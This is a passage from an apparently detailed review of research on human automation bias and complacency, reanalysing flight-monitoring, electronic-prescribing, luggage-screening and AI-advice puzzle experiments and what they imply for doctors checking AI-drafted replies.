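A larger study found the same pattern but a smaller gap. Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, gave the three tasks to 80 people who were not pilots. Participants detected 59% of failures when reliability varied and 41% when it was constant. The standard deviation was about 35 percentage points in both groups, so many people in the constant-reliability group must have done better than many in the variable-reliability group.

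The 18-point gap is also harder to interpret than the one in the original experiment. Everyone in the constant-reliability group had the 87.5% routine, so their automation was more reliable on average as well as steadier, and they had fewer failures to practise on. The 1997 study has the same weakness. Singh and colleagues found in 2007 that people with variable reliability raised more false alarms, so part of their higher detection rate may reflect a greater readiness to press the key, which is a change in response bias rather than in the ability to notice failures.

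The 2007 study also tested whether longer training helps. Half of the participants trained with the automation for 30 minutes and half for 60. Detection was 49% after 30 minutes of training and 51% after 60, which was not a significant difference. However, the longer training only gave people more time with the same kind of automation and did not specifically teach them how it fails.

Participants rated their mental workload before and after the test session on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. The average fell slightly, from 61 to 59 out of 100, even though monitoring in the constant-reliability group got worse over the session. A growing sense of overload therefore probably did not cause the decline in monitoring. Singh and colleagues nevertheless suggest that complacency may be a feature of doing several tasks at once. Their experiment could not test this because every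 participant had all three tasks.

### The attention account

Parasuraman and Manzey review this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argue that attention plays the central role in both complacency and automation bias. The flight simulation illustrates how this could work. A target that drifts off centre needs immediate correction, and a person who ignores it can see the result. The automated dials need no action most of the time, so attention moves to the manual tasks. Because a fault clears after ten seconds and the green light stays on throughout, a person who misses a failure may never find out, and so has no reason to watch the dials more closely.

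On this account, trust and workload are compatible explanations because both affect where people direct their attention. People may look at the automation less because they trust it or because they have other urgent work. The account also explains how someone can look straight at a dial or a medication list and still make an error, because they may be thinking about something else.

The participants in the flight simulations were mostly ordinary adults with ten minutes of practice, but Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts are affected as well as novices. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. The participants in the original experiment had explicit instructions to catch whatever the automation missed, and many of them still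 did not. However, in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists much less often than inexperienced ones.

On this account, either trust or workload can draw a reviewer's attention away from the evidence, so finding that a reviewer did not attend to it does not show which was responsible.

### When checking is the hard part

The main challenge to the view that complacency and automation bias depend on competing tasks comes from *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of studies from both inside and outside the cockpit. Lyell and Coiera searched the literature from 1983 to 2015 and found 890 papers, 40 of which met their criteria. They included only studies in which participants could have done the task by hand and checked whether the automation was right. Six of the 40 were in health care.

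Most of this research came from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The prevailing view in that field was that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks. Lyell and Coiera also found it in people doing a single task, typically diagnosis (working out what is wrong) rather than monitoring (watching for a change).

They explain the difference by verification complexity, which is how hard it is to check whether an automated output is correct. A dial in the flight simulation has low verification complexity, because a person only has to see whether the pointer is in its normal range. A computer's suggested diagnosis has high verification complexity if checking it means reading the patient's history and test results and considering what else could cause the symptoms.

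This explanation is compatible with the flight-simulation results. Checking a dial is so easy that people do it when they have nothing else to do and stop when other tasks need their attention. Checking a diagnosis may take up most of a person's attention even without a second task. Lyell and Coiera therefore conclude that automation bias appears to be associated with the mental load of the decision, whatever its source, and suggest that efforts to reduce the bias might focus on reducing that load.

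The clinic can silence the doctor's phone if other tasks are the problem. But if the check itself is the problem, a doctor in a quiet room will still be tempted to skip it, and the clinic has to make the drafts easier to check.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than a single controlled experiment would provide, because it comes from comparing different studies. Diagnosis differs from dial-watching in many ways besides being harder to check. For example, it requires more knowledge, and people make more errors when they do it on their own. Comparing the results with a control condition without automation would account for those errors, but Lyell and Coiera report that few of the studies tested whether the difference was statistically significant. When verification is complex, it is also unclear whether people fail to check because they lack the time or because they don't think it's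 worth the effort.

All 40 studies predate the AI systems that now write long drafts, so applying the idea to those systems is an extrapolation. It is plausible because each claim in a long draft may need a different piece of evidence. Suppose an AI-drafted reply makes twelve factual claims about a patient's medicines, test results and appointments, and each takes 15 seconds to check. A doctor might read the reply in thirty seconds but would need three minutes to check every claim. If one claim is wrong, a doctor who checks four at random has a one-in-three chance of checking it.

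Even a doctor who checks all twelve could miss something the draft leaves out, such as a warning about side effects. To notice the omission, the doctor has to think about what the reply should contain, which is much of the work the draft was meant to save.

Verification complexity also affects how much time is ample in an experiment. A minute may be plenty to check a one-line reply but far too little to check a page. If reviewers get one minute for each and miss more errors in the longer drafts, time pressure could be the cause even though the limit never changed.

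People do not necessarily check more when there is more to check. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports that participants in Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi's prescribing experiment who consulted the drug reference spent 33.6% of their time on it in simple cases and 19.5% in complex ones. Multiplying these shares by the median time per case gives roughly a minute of checking in both, although the simple cases involved three medicines and the complex ones eight.

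## Electronic prescribing: wrong alerts, interruptions and mental load

The prescribing experiment behind those figures set no time limit, so it shows how far wrong alerts can mislead people who have time to check them. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) also varied how much information each case contained and whether a second task interrupted the work. Wrong alerts caused many extra errors. Interruptions and extra information did not measurably increase that effect, but neither seems to have made the work much harder.

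### Nine patients, each with one dangerous medicine

The participants were 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. Each used a simulated prescribing system for nine fictional patients. For each patient, the student read a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, only one of which was dangerous for that patient. The students had to prescribe everything except what they believed to be a mistake. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

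The decision support consisted of alerts that appeared after a student entered a prescription. The student could then remove the medicine or override the alert and give a reason. For three patients the support was correct and flagged only the dangerous medicine. For another three it was wrong, missing the dangerous medicine and flagging a safe one. For the last three, which formed the unaided arm, the researchers switched the support off and told the students so.

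Each group of three contained a simple case, a simple case with an interruption, and a complex case. Simple cases had six pieces of information, including three medicines, and complex cases had seventeen, including eight medicines. The students could look up any medicine in a standard Australian drug reference, which they could open from the medication chart, the prescription screen or an alert. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check.

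### What the wrong alerts did

In this experiment, an omission error meant prescribing the dangerous medicine when no alert appeared, and a commission error meant withholding a safe medicine because of a false alert. The table compares both with the unaided arm, where students sometimes made the same mistakes.

| Case | Danger missed, no support | Danger missed, wrong support | Difference | Safe medicine withheld, no support | Safe medicine withheld, false alert | Difference |
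|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 33.3 points | 3.3% | 69.2% | 65.8 points |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 24.5 points | 6.0% | 59.5% | 53.5 points |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 26.7 points | 12.5% | 64.2% | 51.7 points |

(Some differences are a tenth of a point off because of rounding.)

The differences measure automation bias. The paper's abstract makes the commission figures of 65.8%, 53.5% and 51.7% look like the shares of students who obeyed the false alert, but the actual shares were 69.2%, 59.5% and 64.2%.

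Omission and commission errors have very different baselines. Across all cases with wrong support, students missed 78% of the dangers, but they missed 49% without any support, so most of those misses might have happened anyway. They withheld the falsely flagged medicine in 64% of cases, compared with 7% when there was no alert. The automation therefore caused nearly all of the commission errors, whereas many of the omission errors probably came from not knowing enough or not looking.

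Correct support cut missed dangers from 49% to 8%. Even support that was right only half the time would therefore have reduced them overall, by about six per hundred cases, but it would also have led students to withhold many safe medicines. The students overrode correct alerts in about 8% of cases, sometimes with reasons such as "patient usual dose".

These effects appeared with no deadline, no queue and, in most cases, no interruption. Automation bias therefore does not require a shortage of time. The experiment tested only the "ample time" condition of the two-speed design described earlier, so it cannot show how much a deadline would worsen the effects.

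### Why the null result is weaker than it looks

The differences in the table were smaller for interrupted cases than for uninterrupted ones, whereas they would be larger if interruptions made students more prone to automation bias. The interaction is 24.5 − 33.3, or about −9 points, for missed dangers and about −12 points for withheld medicines. Comparing complex cases with simple ones gives about −7 points for missed dangers and −14 for withheld medicines. Much of the −14 comes from the unaided arm, where students withheld safe medicines more often in complex cases.

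Lyell and colleagues compared error rates within each arm but did not report a test of these interactions. Students with wrong support, for example, missed 79.3% of dangers when interrupted and 79.2% when not. The researchers concluded that interruptions and complexity had no impact on automation bias.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of interruptions or complexity on the bias. The researchers chose 120 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 points or more between wrong support and no support, and an interaction is harder to detect. If the four error rates used to calculate the interaction came from separate groups of people, the 95% margin of error for missed dangers would be about 17 points either way. The real margin may be narrower, because the same students took part in every condition. On this rough estimate, the results are compatible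 with interruptions or complexity increasing the bias by 8 to 10 points, but not with an increase close to the 23 points in the invented example of bias under haste.

In simple cases, interruptions could also have raised the share of dangers missed by at most 21 percentage points, because students with wrong support already missed almost four in five.

### How strong were the manipulations?

The interruption came once per case, while the student was looking at drug information. To continue, the student had to find three pieces of information, hold them in memory and calculate a dose. This took some mental effort, but the half-finished prescriptions stayed on the screen and the student could take as long as needed to resume work. Lyell and colleagues think these cues may have prevented the interruption from doing harm.

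The timing also limited the test because an interruption that comes only when someone is already checking can make them lose their place, but cannot discourage them from starting to check. A doctor who hears the phone ring while reading the ibuprofen draft may sign it without opening the medication list, and the experiment did not reproduce that situation. Some students were also never interrupted because they did not trigger the second task. The researchers excluded 36 of the 120 unaided cases for this reason but only four of the cases with wrong support, so the two arms no longer contained quite the same people.

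An earlier prescribing experiment by Magrabi, Li and colleagues (2010) also found no effect of interruptions. They too suggested that cues on the screen may have helped people resume, and wrote that further experiments would be needed to rule out an effect. In *Why is it so difficult to measure the effects of interruptions*, Magrabi, Li and colleagues explain that the effect depends heavily on the details of the interruption. Interruptions seem to do less harm at the beginning of a task than in the middle, and longer ones make it harder to resume. A pharmacist who has to leave a half-reviewed chart and go to another unit has nothing there to remind them to return to it.

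Magrabi and colleagues also warn that error rates may not be sensitive enough to reveal the harm from interruptions. The time a person takes to resume a task is easier to measure, but it measures delay rather than error. They calculate that a study comparing the same people with and without interruptions needs 156 participants to detect a small effect on errors, which is more than the prescribing experiment had. That figure is for a simple comparison, not an interaction between factors.

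Other clinical experiments on interruptions had mixed results. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, a simulation of chemotherapy treatment, significantly more nurses made errors when interrupted. The three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* found no effect on doctors' diagnoses. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* reports that emergency doctors read heart tracings for signs of a heart attack just as accurately when the tracing interrupted a student's account of another patient. These studies measured errors in general, not the extra errors caused by wrong automated advice, so even the result for nurses does not show that interruptions increase automation bias.

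The complexity manipulation was more obviously weak. Without support, students missed 45.8% of dangers in simple cases and 48.3% in complex ones, which contained more information. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that the two levels may have been too similar. The complex cases also involved different patients and different dangerous medicines. If those dangers were easier to recognise, they could have cancelled out the effect of having more to read.

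Students could also compensate by taking longer. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple case and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex one. They spent less time on each medicine in complex cases (about 41 seconds, compared with 55 in simple ones), but nothing forced them to speed up. In a clinic with ten minutes for each patient, the complex case would have taken time that the doctor needed for something else.

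A stronger manipulation of task demands can give a different result. Lyell and colleagues contrast their findings with a monitoring experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which some participants watched gauges with the danger zones marked and others had to remember the critical values for four types of reading. Monitoring got worse as the task became more demanding. However, Goddard and colleagues gave general practitioners prescribing cases of varying difficulty and found a different pattern. The doctors' unsupported answers were less accurate on difficult cases than on medium ones, but difficulty had no effect on their commission errors. This is some evidence against the idea that a harder case is enough to increase automation bias.

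### Students who missed the danger reported less mental load

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera published a second analysis of the same experiment in 2018 to test whether high mental load caused automation bias. If it did, students who followed the incorrect decision support should have reported more load than those who resisted it. The result for omission errors was the reverse. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* summarises the finding that students who missed the dangerous medicine experienced significantly lower load than those who caught it. Load did not differ for commission errors.

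Students rated the complex cases as significantly more demanding than the simple ones, so the ratings had some meaning. But the complex cases did not produce more automation bias. Together, these findings are evidence against a simple overload account, in which people try to check the alerts, run out of mental capacity and rely on them instead.

They do not show that low load causes errors. A person's rating of mental load reflects the work they did as well as the work the case required. Suppose two students get the same patient. One looks up all three medicines, compares each with the patient's test results and finds the danger. The other sees no alert and moves on. The second student will probably report less load, because not checking takes less effort. In that case the failure to check caused the low rating, and giving doctors more to think about would not make them more careful.

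High demands could cause a low rating of mental load. A student might look at a list of eight medicines, decide that checking them all is too much trouble and rely on the alerts. The long list would have caused the error, but the student would still report an easy case. The flight simulations are similarly ambiguous, since participants reported slightly less workload after a session in which their monitoring had got worse.

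To get round this problem, a researcher could impose a load that students cannot escape by skipping the checks, such as remembering a string of digits throughout the case. The researcher could also ask students separately how demanding the case was and how hard they had tried. The complexity manipulation was a step in this direction because the researchers controlled it. Although weak, it provides better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation between ratings and errors.

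Clinicians' impressions of their working conditions can also be badly wrong. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a review published in 2026, describes an American study in which observers counted about four interruptions per shift, while staff estimated more than fifty on average. A hospital should not rely only on asking its staff whether they are overloaded, although counting interruptions is not the same as rating mental load.

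### Students checked where the alerts pointed

The third analysis, published in 2019, used the system's log of which drug reference pages each student opened. It left out the interrupted cases because the interruption came while students were checking. The table shows how often students opened the page about the dangerous medicine and how often they then prescribed it anyway.

| Support | Opened the relevant page | Missed the danger after opening it | Missed the danger without opening it |
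|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Wrong | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

Students opened the page only a third as often with wrong support as with no support. When the support was correct, they opened it almost as often as with no support, probably because the alert drew their attention to that medicine. False alerts had the same effect, and students opened the page about the wrongly flagged medicine in 48.9% of cases. They seem to have used the alerts to decide what to check, and they mostly did not check medicines without an alert.

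Support also reduced how much students checked overall. In cases where they opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it without support, 26.6% with wrong support and 18.2% with correct support.

The researchers randomly allocated cases to the support conditions, so it is reasonable to conclude that the support caused students to check less. However, the instructions also differed. The researchers told everyone to double-check at all times, but when the support was off, they also specifically advised students to use the drug reference. This additional reminder may have caused some of the extra checking in the cases without support.

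It is harder to establish whether less checking then caused the errors, because students chose which pages to open. Those who opened the relevant page may have been more careful in general or may already have suspected a problem. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* describes a causal link as very likely. This is plausible, since the page contained the information needed to spot the danger, but the gap between 45.9% and 82.8% probably overstates how many errors would disappear if everyone had to open it.

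Skipping the page also cannot explain all of the extra errors. Without support, students skipped it in 127 of 240 cases and missed the danger in 73 of those. With wrong support, they skipped it in 203 cases, or 76 more. Even if they had missed the danger in all 76, the total would have been 149 errors, but they made 168. Assuming that wrong support never encouraged anyone to open the page, some students who would have skipped it anyway therefore seem to have thought less about the medicine when no alert appeared.

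Students sometimes missed the danger even after opening the page. Reliance on the alerts may lead to this "looking but not seeing", but unaided students also missed the danger in 35.4% of the cases in which they had opened the page. The rate with wrong support was about ten percentage points higher, but it comes from only 37 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Similarly, a doctor who opens the medication list may overlook the warfarin even without an AI draft.

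The log is stronger evidence about time pressure than the mental-load ratings. The information was one or two clicks away and nobody was waiting, yet when the support was wrong, students did not open the relevant page in 85% of cases. They may have trusted the alerts, which the researchers had described as highly accurate. They may also have found checking tedious, since their reward, two cinema vouchers and a certificate, did not depend on how well they prescribed. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

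### From students to busy clinicians

The students' average age was 24, fewer than 6% had been trained on an electronic prescribing system, and more than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. An experienced doctor would recognise more of the dangers from memory. Practising clinicians also see many alerts and frequently override them, so false alerts might mislead them less often than they misled the students. But familiarity with alerts could also make omission errors more likely, if doctors have learned from years of mostly reliable warnings to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

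There is some evidence that qualified doctors are also susceptible. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) reports a prescribing study in which people changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 5.2% of all cases after seeing the computer's advice. This appears to be the study of general practitioners by Goddard and colleagues. The figure is not comparable with the students' much higher rate of commission errors, because it includes cases in which the advice was right and because the doctors had already committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

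The support was also wrong in half of the cases where it was on, far more often than a clinician would see. The students received no feedback during the experiment, so they may not have noticed how unreliable it was. A clinician whose system fails once in several hundred prescriptions would have even less reason to check.

Hospital records suggest workload matters for prescribing in general. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* reviewed 44,726 prescribed medicines in eight Scottish hospitals and found errors in 7.5% of them. Error rates were higher on wards with faster patient turnover and where patients had more medicines. Seniority made a fairly small difference, with an error rate of 7.4% for doctors in their first year after qualifying and 6.3% for consultants. The 2026 review of emergency departments includes an observational study of 36 doctors in which interruptions, multitasking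 and fatigue were all associated with more errors.

Neither of these findings separates errors caused by following a computer from errors that a tired or hurried doctor would have made alone. Busy wards may also have sicker patients, whose prescriptions are harder to get right. The prescribing experiment avoided those problems by giving students the same kinds of case with and without support. However, the students dealt with one patient at a time and could take as long as they liked, which few hospital doctors can do.

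## Luggage and medical image search under short and long time limits

In visual-search experiments, people look for a weapon or another target in an image, often with only a few seconds per image. Researchers can halve the time limit without changing the automated aid. Results differ on whether a shorter limit makes people rely more on the aid, partly because some limits were much tighter than others and few experiments measured reliance directly.

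### When there is almost no time to look

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people detect targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Some participants had little time and others had more, and the aid was either highly reliable or not. Those with less time were more likely to depend on the aid. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance fell under time pressure when its reliability was low.

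*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes another experiment by Rice and Keller that suggests how hurrying can help. In that account, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while hurried people tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better. Rice and colleagues suggest time pressure as a possible way to correct people's relying too little on good automation.

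Everyone in the comparison had an aid, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop with the less reliable aid came from following bad advice, even though the result looks like automation bias under time pressure.

Tunstall and Rice also varied how hard the target was to find, and the benefit of time pressure was smaller for easy targets. This suggests that people fall back on the aid when they can't find their own answer in time. Someone who spots the target at once needs the aid less, even in a hurry. If so, the extra compliance comes from a lack of time and should disappear when people have enough of it.

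*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) reports an experiment in which 72 students at New Mexico State University used an aid that was 95% reliable. They did two sessions, each either hurried or unhurried. Students who had hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they had to hurry again. They kept complying with the aid even when they had more time to overrule it, apparently because they had learned that complying worked well.

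This was probably a good habit, since the aid was right 95% of the time. But it makes trust harder to separate from lack of time, because a lack of time in one session produced something like trust in the next. Similarly, a doctor who learns to use AI drafts during a busy winter might keep signing them quickly in the spring, even with more time to check them.

### Luggage screening with 4.5 or 9 seconds

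Three studies from the Technische Universität Berlin used less extreme limits. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) ran two experiments in which people inspected X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. Every participant worked under both time limits. Some had no aid, some had a highly reliable one, and some had a less reliable one.

The two experiments differed in when the advice appeared. In the first, participants saw it before inspecting the image, and the shorter limit made performance worse both with and without an aid. In the second, they inspected the image first, then saw the advice and made a final decision. Here the shorter limit hurt only those who worked without an aid. (Swaroop and colleagues also compared advice given before and after people's own answers in their alien puzzles.)

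The first experiment gives little evidence that people rely more on automation when hurried. The highly reliable aid mostly performed better alone than people did with it, so if they had relied on it more under time pressure, their performance should have fallen less.

In the second experiment, people probably relied more on the advice when they were hurried. They had half as long to form their own view, and those without an aid gave worse answers as a result. If aided participants' final answers were no worse when hurried, the advice presumably compensated for the lost time.

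It is less certain why the order should matter. One possible reason is that only advice given before the search can affect it, for example by leading someone to stop early. The comparison between the two orders is also weaker than the one between the two time limits, because Rieger and Manzey changed the order between experiments, not within one.

Rice and Keller found that time pressure improved overall performance, but neither of these experiments did. Hurried people could still have accepted more of both the good and the bad advice, because the two effects could cancel out in overall performance.

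### Recording what people inspected

A follow-up study, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey's *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), measured checking more directly. It showed 45 novices an X-ray image of a bag for a fifth of a second and then greyed it out. To see more, participants had to use the mouse to move a window that revealed about 6% of the image at a time. Each part turned grey again when the window moved on. The computer recorded how much of the image a participant had uncovered before deciding whether the bag held a gun or a knife.

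A screener's final answer is weak evidence of whether they checked the bag. Suppose the aid correctly marks a bag as safe, and two screeners let it pass. Their answers are identical even if one looked through the whole bag and the other looked at none of it. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because a screener can miss a knife after a thorough search. The inspected area distinguishes the two screeners because it measures how much of the bag each one looked at.

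Measuring the inspected area works best for bags without a weapon. People stop searching once they find a knife, so a small area may mean only that they found it quickly. When there is no weapon, the area shows how much searching they thought was enough.

The window shows where people looked, but not whether they noticed what was there. A screener can move it across a knife without recognising it, just as the prescribing students sometimes opened the right reference page and still missed the danger. Moving the window also takes more effort than moving one's eyes, which might tempt people to check less. However, Rieger and colleagues note that an earlier luggage study by Jason McCarley, which tracked eye movements, found a similar effect of hurrying. People told to favour speed inspected less of the image and looked at each point for less time.

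Participants had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag, with a countdown in the corner of the screen. Each judged 240 bags, half of them with an aid. In the aided half, a green or red circle appeared before the bag, and a frame of the same colour then surrounded the image. The aid was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed weapon in each block of 60 bags. The researchers told participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and let them decide whether to follow it.

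| Measure | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90.4% | 83.7% | 88.3% | 86.3% |
| Extra area inspected when there was no weapon | 22.7 points | 16.8 points | 22.0 points | 18.0 points |
| Extra time taken when there was no weapon | 3.4 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

(The time figures cover correct answers only. The first two columns average over aided and unaided bags, and the last two average over both time limits.)

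Time pressure lowered accuracy by almost seven points, mainly because people missed more weapons. Some of the extra misses may have happened because the countdown ran out, since giving no answer counted as "no threat". The hurried group tried to compensate by moving the window faster, uncovering 14.7% of the image per second compared with 11.3% in the other group. They inspected about as much of the image as people with more time when it contained a weapon, but stopped searching sooner when it didn't.

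### Did the aid change how much people checked?

The aid also made people stop sooner, but only on bags without a weapon. Most of those bags had a green frame, which participants seem to have taken as a reason to end the search. People normally inspected more of a bag when it held no weapon, and the aid reduced this difference only slightly, from 22 to 18 percentage points. This average includes falsely flagged bags, where a red frame may have made people search longer, so the reduction after a green frame could be larger than four points.

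Judging from the averages, the aid lowered participants' accuracy on bags without a weapon from roughly 87% when they worked alone to 83%. It made almost no difference for bags with a weapon.

This allows a rough estimate of automation bias. The aid falsely flagged eight of the 30 weapon-free bags in each block. If its correct green frames did no harm, the whole loss of about four points must have come from those eight bags, or about 15 extra errors per hundred false alarms. If the green frames prevented some errors, the false alarms must have caused more than that. The figure is still probably well below the 50 to 65 points that false alerts added in the prescribing experiment. The participants in this study could judge the evidence for themselves and were good at it.

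The experiment provides much less evidence about omission errors. Each participant saw only two bags in which the aid had missed a weapon, both near the end of a block, so there were about 90 such trials in total, divided between two time limits.

If hurried people relied more on the aid, time pressure and the aid should interact. Rieger and colleagues found no such interaction on any measure and conclude that there was no evidence of greater dependence under pressure. The result resembles the invented example of steady bias.

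However, overall accuracy was a poor test of this. The hurried group was right 83.7% of the time, and the aid was right 85% of the time. If hurried participants had followed the aid on every bag, their accuracy would hardly have changed, so a large increase in reliance could have gone unnoticed.

Two other measures, willingness to call a bag dangerous and search time, are more informative. The aid was prone to false alarms, so if hurried people relied on it more, it should have made them more willing to call a bag dangerous, by a larger margin than it did for people with more time. It should also have shortened their searches more. Neither difference was detectable, but with 45 people split between two time limits, the study could have missed a modest effect.

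The researchers also excluded three people from the hurried group who, in the second half of the experiment, either gave no answers or uncovered none of the image before answering. Someone who answers without uncovering any of the image must be guessing, relying on the brief preview or following the aid. If any of the three had the aid in that half, excluding them may have removed the most extreme cases of reliance on it from the sample.

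Hurried participants rated the aid lower than the others did in the questionnaires, which does not suggest that hurrying made people trust it more. Rieger and colleagues report average usefulness ratings of 2.68 in the hurried group and 3.15 in the other, on a four-point scale. Hurried participants also rated the aid as less reliable, although it was equally reliable in both groups. They found the work more frustrating too, which may have affected their view of the aid. Rieger and colleagues report no significance tests for these ratings, so the differences are only weak evidence.

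### Why the drone and luggage results differ

Rieger and colleagues offer several reasons why they did not find what Rice and colleagues found. The earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which might have forced people to depend on the aid. The Berlin task was also fairly easy and the aid only moderately reliable, so it made sense not to depend on it too much.

That last point fits the unhurried group better than the hurried one. On a measure of sensitivity similar to d′, the aid scored 2.59 on its own, people with 10 seconds scored 2.81, and people with 5 seconds scored 1.96. The hurried group could probably have done better by relying more on the aid, at least for bags they had barely searched, but apparently they did not rely on it more.

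The reliability of the aid also cannot be the whole explanation, because the first experiment of 2020 included a highly reliable aid and hurrying still hurt aided performance. The strength of the time pressure is a more plausible explanation. Five seconds left enough time for a real search, since hurried participants took 3.2 seconds on average when they answered correctly. They could also use shortcuts other than the aid. For example, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image, and hurried participants were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was there than when it was elsewhere. With 10 seconds, the location made no difference to accuracy.

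If this explanation is right, reliance may stay fairly steady as time gets shorter and then rise sharply once people can no longer search at all. Testing only two time limits cannot reveal a sudden change like this. The same limit also puts more pressure on slow searchers than on fast ones. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes studies that address this by setting each person's limit based on how they performed without one.

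### Two readings of the Berlin experiments

In the third Berlin study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022), participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Each person worked under both high and low time pressure, which changed from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in the other. A mouse-controlled window again recorded how much they searched.

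Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, cite this study as evidence that reliance rises under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite "Rieger and Manzey, 2022" for the opposite finding, that people rely less on automation when time is critical. Their reference list shows that they mean the luggage experiments with 4.5 and 9 seconds, which appeared online in 2020 and in print in 2022. The two papers are therefore describing different experiments.

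Neither description quite matches the original abstracts. The luggage abstract reports that hurrying hurt performance with the aid when the advice came first but not when it came second. It does not report that reliance fell, and the second result points, if anything, towards more reliance.

Rieger and Manzey report that people searched the medical images less under time pressure and also less when they had the aid. Hua and colleagues combine these effects into a single finding, that people searched less when both hurried and aided, and infer that reliance on the aid had increased. The two separate effects are not enough to support that inference, because hurried people search less even without an aid.

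Suppose, with invented figures, that people working alone inspect 60% of an image when they have plenty of time and 40% when they are hurried. With the aid, they inspect 45% and 25%. People search least when they are both hurried and aided, but the aid reduces searching by 15 percentage points whether or not they are hurried. Time pressure would have increased reliance in this sense only if the aid had reduced searching more when people were hurried.

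The sensitivity results give Hua and colleagues better support. Time pressure made people worse at telling images with a target from images without one when they worked alone, but not when they had the aid. If hurried people looked at less of the image and still answered as well, the aid was probably contributing more to their answers. The second luggage experiment relied on the same indirect inference. A more direct test would count how often people accepted the aid's wrong recommendations under each time limit.

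Rieger and Manzey take the shorter searches as a sign that people followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. But people working with the aid had lower sensitivity than the aid alone at every level of time pressure, so they must have overruled some of its correct recommendations, even when the aid was highly reliable and they had little time to search.

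## Logic puzzles and hotel reviews: timers, pay and the order of advice

Swaroop and colleagues ran that more direct test with their alien puzzles. When people saw the AI's advice before answering, they followed 41% of its wrong or inferior recommendations even without a timer, and a timer raised that to 59%.

### How the puzzles worked

Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a "treatment plan" made up of rules. In one example, the alien had thirst, bloating, vomiting, a migraine and brain fog. Under one rule, brain fog led to low blood pressure. Under another, an alien with low blood pressure, thirst, bloating and a migraine could take tranquillisers. Vitamins would also have worked, but accounted for fewer symptoms and so earned only half credit. The other three medicines were wrong.

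The AI named a medicine and gave one intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, as its reason. Participants could check whether the medicine would work by following a single chain of rules, but they had to try the other medicines to check whether it was the best. Someone who accepted an inferior medicine may therefore have checked that it would work without comparing it with the others. Swaroop and colleagues still include such cases in the overreliance rate and do not report inferior and wrong medicines separately.

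Some participants always saw the advice before answering. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their minds. Another group got a random mix of puzzles with advice before answering, advice after a first answer, or no advice, and a smaller group never saw advice.

### What the timer changed

In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes, either with timers on screen throughout or with none.

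| Group | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice second | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

When advice came first, overreliance rose 18 points under the timer, from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). This suggests that about 70% of the overreliance under the timer (41/59) would have occurred without it. That figure is rough because each group had only about 46 people, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 53% to 86%.

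Misplaced trust also doesn't explain the whole 70%. The group without timers still had a fixed 20-minute session and instructions to get through as many patients as possible, so some of them may have hurried too. Others probably made their own mistakes and happened to choose the same medicine as the AI, since people who worked alone scored only 0.66 even with no timer.

Mistakes people would have made without the AI may also account for part of the 18-point rise. The timer cut the unaided group's score by 15 points, and a hurried person working alone might well stop at the first medicine that fits, which would sometimes be the inferior one. To subtract these errors, we would need to know how often unaided people chose the medicine the AI would have recommended. Swaroop and colleagues do not report this, so their experiment does not give the automation effect at each speed, even though it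 has an unaided group.

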